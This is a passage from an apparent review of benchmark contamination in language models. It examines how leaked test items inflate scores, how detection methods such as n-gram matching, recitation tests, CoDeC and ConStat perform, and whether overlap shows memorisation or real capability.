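A third possibility is that the clean part is contaminated too. Suppose a model would score 50% without any leak, but 60% of the items have leaked and it scores 70% on those. Its overall score is 62%, 12 points too high. If a check flags only half of the leaked items, the other half stay in the clean part and raise the score there to 58.6%, so the EPG is 3.4 points instead of 12. If every item had leaked, the EPG would be zero even though the score would be 20 points too high.

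Even with a perfect detector, models may score no higher on flagged items than on unflagged ones, because training on duplicates of the flagged items can raise scores on the unflagged ones just as much, as it did with the MuSR mysteries.

### Cleaned tests and cleaned training data

Yang and colleagues made the usual comparison for IronLLM, Xpeng's small model. On all eight benchmarks they list, the score on the remaining items was within 2.3 points of the original. The largest drop was on GSM8K, from 78.6 to 76.9, an EPG of 1.7 points. The score on MBPP rose from 45.0 to 47.3, an EPG of −2.3, and four other scores rose slightly. They conclude that contamination had a limited effect on their results.

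That reading is reasonable, particularly because their rule considers answers as well as questions and so should favour the leaks most likely to matter. But they don't report how many items they flagged. The 1.7 points on GSM8K could come from a gap of 34 points on 5% of the items or 3.4 points on half of them. The figures also aren't corrected for difficulty, so a gain could be hidden if the flagged items are harder.

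Training one model with the flagged documents and another without them avoids the problem of difficulty, because both models answer the same questions. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, ran this comparison on the English web pages that they later translated into 36 languages. They searched about 155 million documents for runs of 8 to 13 words or tokens from a large set of benchmarks and flagged 34,969 documents, or about 0.02%. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, once with the flagged documents and once without. The two versions scored about the same throughout training, and the researchers decided not to decontaminate the released corpus.

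The experiment had little chance of finding an effect. Two thirds of the flagged documents (23,275) matched BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that was not among the five benchmarks used to compare the models. Of the matches with those five, 3,034 were with HellaSwag and only 269 with the other four combined. The filter also ignored n-grams that occurred ten times or more, to skip common phrases. A test question with ten or more copies would therefore have stayed in both versions of the data, and planted-leak experiments suggest that such repeated leaks are the most likely to raise scores. Although the result is good evidence that removing these documents made no difference to a small model, it is weak evidence that the corpus contains no harmful leaks.

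### Flags on questions and flags on answers

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) is the closest early comparison of the two kinds of match. It looked for overlap between the official training and test sets of three collections of factual questions. Software found the test answers that also occurred in the training set. For 1,000 items from each test, annotators then looked for training questions that asked the same thing as the test question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one of the collections, Natural Questions.

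| Model | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, answering from memory | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, answering from memory | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, reading Wikipedia passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, copying the answer to the most similar training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

About a third of the items had question overlap. Without them, BART's overall score would fall from 26.5% to about 7%, an EPG of roughly 20 points. The nearest-neighbour method, which can only copy, scored slightly higher than BART on the overlapping items, so memorisation could account for BART's entire score on them.

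The "question overlap" group is a query-response match despite its name, because Lewis and colleagues required the training question to have the same answer. The table therefore compares matches in both question and answer with matches in the answer alone, and has no group for questions that appeared without their answers. Models may also score higher with answer overlap than with no overlap partly because the questions are easier. Common answers, such as countries and small numbers, are more likely to occur in a training set and are easier to guess.

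Li and colleagues separated items with only the question online from items with both the question and answer online. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B scored 68.8% on clean items, 71.6% on items with both online, and 56.7% on items with only the question online. Seeing a question is unlikely to have made the model 12 points worse at answering it, so the question-only items are probably harder. Judging from the published scores, about half of them are science and mathematics questions, where the model is weaker. But the mix of subjects explains only about 3 of the 12 points, because the model would still have scored about 66% on these items if it had matched its clean score in each subject area.

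The search method may explain some of the rest. To count as a match, a page had to contain roughly three quarters of the combined wording of the question and answer. A page without the answer could match only if the question made up most of that wording, which favours long problems with short answers, such as calculations. Whatever the cause, the 15-point difference between the two flagged groups can't measure how much a leaked answer raises a model's score.

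Singh and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on HellaSwag and PIQA, restricting longest match to either the question or the correct answer. Matches in the answer alone gave higher ConTAM curves, meaning they were better at picking out items on which the models did well. However, the models answered these tests by choosing the option to which they assigned the highest probability. An answer made up of common phrases is more likely to match the corpus, and any language model will also tend to assign it a higher probability, so these flags may again have selected easier items.

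A proper test would use one model, one corpus and one set of items:

1. Search the corpus for each item's query and response separately, and record whether they occur in the same document.
2. Sort the items into five groups: query only, response only, both in one document, both in separate documents, and neither.
3. Train a twin without the matching documents.
4. Compare the two models' scores within each group.

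A query-only rule flags every item whose query matches, while a paired rule flags only items whose query and response appear in the same document. The rules disagree only on items with a query match alone, so these items are the most informative. If the model scores no higher than its twin on them, the query-only rule's extra flags do not identify inflated scores. If it scores higher, requiring the response would miss real inflation. The comparison should also include reworded items, since a poor detector could put them in the wrong group.

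No published study appears to have run this test. The planted-leak experiments compared models that had seen different parts of an item but did not test which items each similarity measure would flag.

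## Does a match show memorisation, and does a clean result show capability?

Matches and clean results both describe the training data. A model may have forgotten a test item that was in the data, or may be able to solve it without having memorised it, so a match does not show memorisation. A clean result does not show that the model has the skill the test should measure, because the model may have learned the item from a copy that the search missed.

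### Four claims

Someone who says that a model "has memorised the test" may mean any of four things:

1. The item was in the training data.
2. The model can recite the item.
3. The model's score rose because of the item.
4. The model could not have solved the item otherwise.

Query-only and query-response similarity bear directly only on the first claim, because neither measure involves running the model.

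The last two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a model that has never seen the tank problem solves it in six attempts out of ten, then solves it every time after training on a copy. The leak raised its score, but the model could already solve the problem.

What a model can do without the leak also limits how much the leak can add. If a share f of the items leaked, and the model would have scored b_F on them anyway, then the leaked items can inflate the overall score by at most

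f × (100% − b_F)

With 30% of the items leaked, the limit is 24 points for a model that would have scored 20% on them, but only 3 points for one that would have scored 90%. The same overlap figure can therefore matter a lot for a weak model and very little for a strong one. (The limit leaves out any gain on items that did not leak, which training on semantic duplicates can also produce.)

### Memorising and exploiting

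Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, made an early attempt to separate the second claim from the third. They pre-trained BERT, an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with a sentiment test called SST-5. Each test sentence came with its correct label, so these were paired leaks. They left 1,000 other test sentences out, fine-tuned the model on the task, and measured two differences between the seen and unseen sentences:

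- **Memorisation** is how much more often the model fills in the correct label for seen sentences before fine-tuning.
- **Exploitation** is how much more accurate the model is on seen sentences after fine-tuning.

With 200 copies of the data, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than 1. The model could still recall some labels, but this barely helped it on the test.

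By contrast, when the copies came in the first third of pre-training, exploitation reached 17 points, higher than memorisation. When they came at the end, the model remembered many of the labels but did not exploit them. A test of recall would therefore have identified the wrong model as having the inflated score. This was partly because the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, fell during training. With a constant rate, late copies had a larger effect on both measures.

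These models were very small by today's standards, and exploitation varied with the random seed used in fine-tuning. The numbers probably don't carry over to current models, but the experiment shows that either recall or benefit can occur without the other.

### Leaks that fade

A model can also lose the benefit of a leak during later training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the pre-training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They repeated each group of questions a different number of times and left out 10,000 questions. They also removed near-duplicates, so that training on one question would not give away the answer to another.

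The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularised it.

| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

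Four copies raised the accuracy of the two larger models by 15 points. But developers now usually train on far more text than the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on over ten times that amount. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

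In another experiment, all the copies appeared near the beginning of training, followed by clean text. After another five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text, even questions with 144 copies no longer had an advantage. Part of the advantage remained when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, so it mattered that the text was new.

They also inserted four copies each of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy immediately rose by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points on HellaSwag and PIQA and no significant gain on the other two.

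Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. The direct contribution of an update at step t₁ shrinks by step t₂ to a fraction

w = ∏ (1 − γᵢλ), for i from t₁ + 1 to t₂

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step preserves 99.997% of an earlier update, and 100,000 steps preserve about 5%. In the experiments, models forgot the leaked questions even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. This is only a rough guide, since early data also influence a model indirectly, by changing how it learns from later data.

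### Capacity and incentive

The same leak can thus have a large effect or almost none. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss). The incentive depends on the "dose", the share of training tokens that comes from the benchmark.

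According to figures from Bordt and colleagues, one copy of 10,000 questions has about 0.5 million tokens, or 0.003% of the 15.5 billion tokens in a Chinchilla-optimal training run for their 774-million-parameter model. With 15 times as much training text, that share falls to 0.0002%, and memorising the questions reduces the average loss by a fifteenth as much.

Dose cannot be the whole explanation, because timing matters too. Bordt and colleagues found that a given number of copies had the strongest effect when spread evenly through training, and Kocyigit and colleagues found the same for translation. But the idea of dose exposes a weakness in how developers report overlap. A statement such as "6% of the test items matched" leaves out the number of copies, the size of the corpus and the training phase, all of which affect whether the matches matter.

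### Leaks that resurface

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the effect of leaked test items on scores can seem to fade and then return. They took four base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and continued pre-training them on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items in the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first but fell back to about the level of the clean models by the end.

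They then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contained no test items. They used SFT for some models and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, for others. In almost every case the contaminated model was now more than 2 points ahead of the clean one, and the largest gap was about 4 points. After SFT the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks, but after GRPO they also had a smaller lead on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked.

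The gaps are small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. GSMPlus also consists of edited GSM8K problems, so a gain there is weak evidence of broader skill. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a leak is harmless just because a base model's score looks normal. Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting in models that had only been pre-trained, while most people use models that have been trained much further.

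### Reciting the question

One way to test the second claim is to give a model the beginning of an item and see whether it writes the rest. This needs no access to the training data, and a long, exact continuation seems hard to explain unless the model has seen the text.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that reproduces a text must have been trained on it. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. Then they deleted those passages from the data and trained new models. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

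Some of the surviving passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to complete a target text using data that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with that text. An n-gram search that finds no match therefore doesn't rule out recitation.

Predictability is a particular problem for test questions, because their endings often follow from their beginnings. If a model is given the first 80% of the tank question, it has only five or six words left to predict, roughly "the tank be completely empty?" It could guess most of them without having seen the question before.

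To measure how much this matters, Anand sorted the MATH-500 problems by the number of words left after the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was flagged for a close match on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25. For the seven models tested, 49% to 73% of the flags came from the short endings.

Anand also used problems from the AIME 2026 competition, which took place after all seven models were released. Any flag on these problems is a false positive if it is taken to show that the problem was in the training data. When the models were given 80% of a problem, 6.2% of their continuations matched the ending exactly. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that the models had left to complete. There were no exact matches when the models were given 60% or less of the problem.

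The test also seems to miss leaks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger one, completed only 2.6% exactly. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from the leaked problems even though it can no longer recite most of them, but nobody has measured this.

For Olmo 3, too, recitation was not more common on problems found in the corpus. Anand searched the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for a 15-word passage from each problem. Olmo 3 was flagged on 1 of the 28 problems whose passage was in the web portion of that data, but on 16 of the 163 problems whose passage was nowhere in it. Because the older corpus is an imperfect substitute, this tests Olmo 3's own exposure only indirectly.

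Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words to complete, preferring exact matches, comparing several model families and treating a negative result as weak evidence.

### Reproducing the answer

Being able to reproduce a task's reference solution is more useful to a model than being able to reproduce only the question. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for models that could reproduce solutions in this benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In each task, the model receives a bug report or feature request and the code of a real Python project, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The reference solution is the change that the project's developers made.

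OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. Language-model judges rated the replies and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

The published examples differ in strength:

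- Gemini received only a task's ID and a request for its text and fix. It reproduced details of the description and the exact new pattern for checking usernames.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a description that said the program should not query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the fix, including a check for a missing password. The hint gives away the first half of that fix but not the second.
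- Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the fix deleted these lines, so they were in the project before the fix, and a model that takes the test can read them there.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall. The examples also don't show where the models learned the fixes. Once a project accepts a fix, later copies of its code include it, so training on those copies includes the response without the benchmark's query. A search for the task descriptions would miss this.

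In most pre-training experiments, leaked responses alone barely raised scores. They may matter more here because some of the tests require details that the task does not mention. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One task, for instance, can be passed only with a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description.

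A skilled programmer who has never seen the fix is unlikely to choose the same name, but a model that has memorised it can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. This is better evidence for the third and fourth claims than recitation, because it connects a memorised detail to a task the model would otherwise probably have failed.

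### Detectors that use only the model

Researchers have developed statistical tests for cases where a model does not recite anything. One, CDD, samples 50 answers to the same question and counts how many are nearly identical to the model's most likely answer, on the assumption that a model that has memorised a solution will keep repeating it.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned models with 70 to 410 million parameters on data that included leaked questions and answers. For the largest model, CDD did better than chance in 7 of 27 conditions, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, did so in 26. When fine-tuning changed only a small fraction of the parameters, the models learned from the leaked examples but still gave varied answers, so CDD did not detect the contamination even when the data held ten copies of the leaked examples.

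In this study, the perplexity test, which examined only the test questions, detected the presence of test data in training better than CDD, which examines the responses a model writes. This was true even though responses are usually more closely related to what raises a score. Sela measured detection and training loss, not benchmark gains, so the results do not show whether the undetected leaks raised scores.

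Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced another approach, called CoDeC. It compares how well a model predicts an item with and without other items from the same dataset in front of it. For unfamiliar data, the extra items usually help by showing the style and format. For data the model already knows, they add little and can disrupt what it has memorised. The score is the share of items on which the extra context makes the prediction worse:

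S = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

N is the number of items, Δ(xᵢ) is the change in the average log-probability of item xᵢ, and the bracket equals 1 when the change is negative.

CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, which means a training dataset had a 99.9% chance of scoring higher than an unseen one. But Zawalski and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data, because related or synthetic data can also raise it. After they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen.

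This is a serious limitation for benchmarks with an official training set, because developers may train on that set but not on the test set, and the two usually look alike. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on this and other problems. The other two were LLM Dataset Inference, which compares a suspect set with a similar set that the model has not seen, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which uses a comparison set written by a language model. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

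One experiment tested three sizes of OLMo 2, which had trained on GSM8K's training set but not on its test set or on either set from MMLU or DROP. Each detection method gave 18 verdicts, of which LLM Dataset Inference got 12 right, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference 13 and CoDeC 9. Only three of the 18 should have been positive, so labelling every set "not in the data" would have been right 15 times.

The methods failed for different reasons. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training sets of MMLU and DROP, probably because they differ from the test sets in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs far more text than most benchmarks contain. With small samples, software could easily tell the real text from the synthetic text without using the model under test. In that setting, 12 of 32 verdicts were correct, which rose to 23 when the generator had much more training data. CoDeC gave nearly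 the same score to the training and test sets of the same dataset.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes audits with an unsuitable comparison set, which can produce false accusations, from audits that are too small, which can make a contaminated model look clean.

### Reading an overlap figure

A high score with no detected overlap can have several explanations besides general skill. The search may have missed reworded copies, as the published filters did with nearly all of the MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The model may have learned from the outputs of a contaminated model. Its developers may have chosen training settings based on benchmark scores, which Dekoninck and colleagues count as a possible source of contamination even though no test item enters the data. Training may also have focused so heavily on one narrow type of task that the model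 does well on a benchmark of that type and poorly elsewhere.

A match does not disprove skill either. Suppose a model's training data contains the tank question and its solution. If the model still answers 15 when the question is changed so that the tank holds 80 litres and leaks 5 an hour, it is probably reciting. If it gives the right answer for many different tanks, it can do this kind of problem, even if it also remembers the original. The match is only a reason not to count the original question as evidence of skill.

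### Matched benchmarks and fresh items

The changed tank question is a small example of a more general approach, which is to compare a model's score on the benchmark with its score on similar items. Dekoninck and colleagues turned this into a statistical test, ConStat, in 2024. Because the new items may be harder or easier, they first run a set of reference models on both benchmarks. If the suspect model outscores 70% of the reference models on the new items, they expect it to outscore about 70% on the original as well. The estimated inflation is

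δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S_D(M) and S_ref(M) are the model's scores on the original and reference benchmarks, and H converts the second into an expected score on the first. In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

The choice of reference items determines what the test can find:

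| Reference items | What a drop in the score suggests |
|---|---|
| The same problems, reworded | The model relies on the original wording |
| New problems of the same kind | The model benefits from having seen these particular problems |
| A different benchmark for the same skill | The model has learned this benchmark's style or type of task |

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models they had fine-tuned on leaked or reworded items. It detected 89% of the models that relied on the original wording and 98% of those that benefited from particular problems. The best of the older methods detected 85% and 71%, respectively, with thresholds tuned on data that an outside auditor would not have.

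The method can still miss inflation that most models share. If the reference models have also trained on the original benchmark, the expected score will be too high and δ too low. The first two comparisons would also miss the kind of gain seen with the MuSR mysteries, because that gain extended to new mysteries. Only a different benchmark could reveal it, and a lower score there might instead reflect a difference between the two tests.

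Schaeffer and colleagues used the first comparison, and another with changed numbers, on their small models with planted MATH problems. In both cases, even heavily contaminated models fell to almost 0%, as did the clean models, which had no mathematical skill. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on few or no copies of the problems. Such a sharp drop could be a useful sign of recitation, but larger models may be less affected by both changes.

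Results on items written after a model's training are easier to interpret, because the training data cannot contain copies of those items. It may still contain equivalent ones. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. New items can also differ in difficulty from the old ones, so they work best with reference models tested on both sets.

New benchmarks don't stay fresh for long. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The scores alone don't show whether the models improved that much or learned some of the tasks. Tasks that experts write and keep private avoid much of this problem but cost more.

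For agents, researchers can pair each benchmark task with a similar public task from outside the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used such pairs to test whether models were better at finding the files to change in benchmark tasks than in control tasks. Models did slightly better on the benchmark tasks in every comparison, but all the main intervals for the difference included zero. Even a clear gap would not have shown that leaked training data caused it, because the paired tasks may differ in other ways.

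### The case for covering common tasks

Some of what these methods flag as contamination may just be good training. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that developers want to measure performance on "unseen" tasks but train on internet-scale text, which probably contains examples of almost any task. This makes it hard to distinguish a leaked test item from an ordinary training example.

One can take this argument further. People ask models to sort lists, calculate volumes and fix common bugs. A model that has practised these tasks, as students practise on problems like those in an exam, is more useful than one that has not, and its users have no reason to care whether it could have worked out the formula for a sphere's volume unaided. On this view, removing every semantic duplicate of MBPP from the training data would make a model worse at ordinary programming just to keep a benchmark clean.

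The argument is strong when the benchmark items are themselves tasks that people need done. It is weaker when the items are a proxy for something broader, as the MuSR mysteries are for reasoning in general. It fails for details such as the name `get_annotation`, which helps a model pass one hidden test but is of little use for fixing other software.

How readers use the score also matters. If one developer has covered a benchmark's tasks thoroughly in training and another has not, the difference between their models' scores may correctly predict which model is better at those tasks but not which is better at unfamiliar ones. Developers who defend such training as a source of real ability can test this claim by checking whether the gains extend to other benchmarks. In experiments so far, gains have extended to related tests in some cases but not others.
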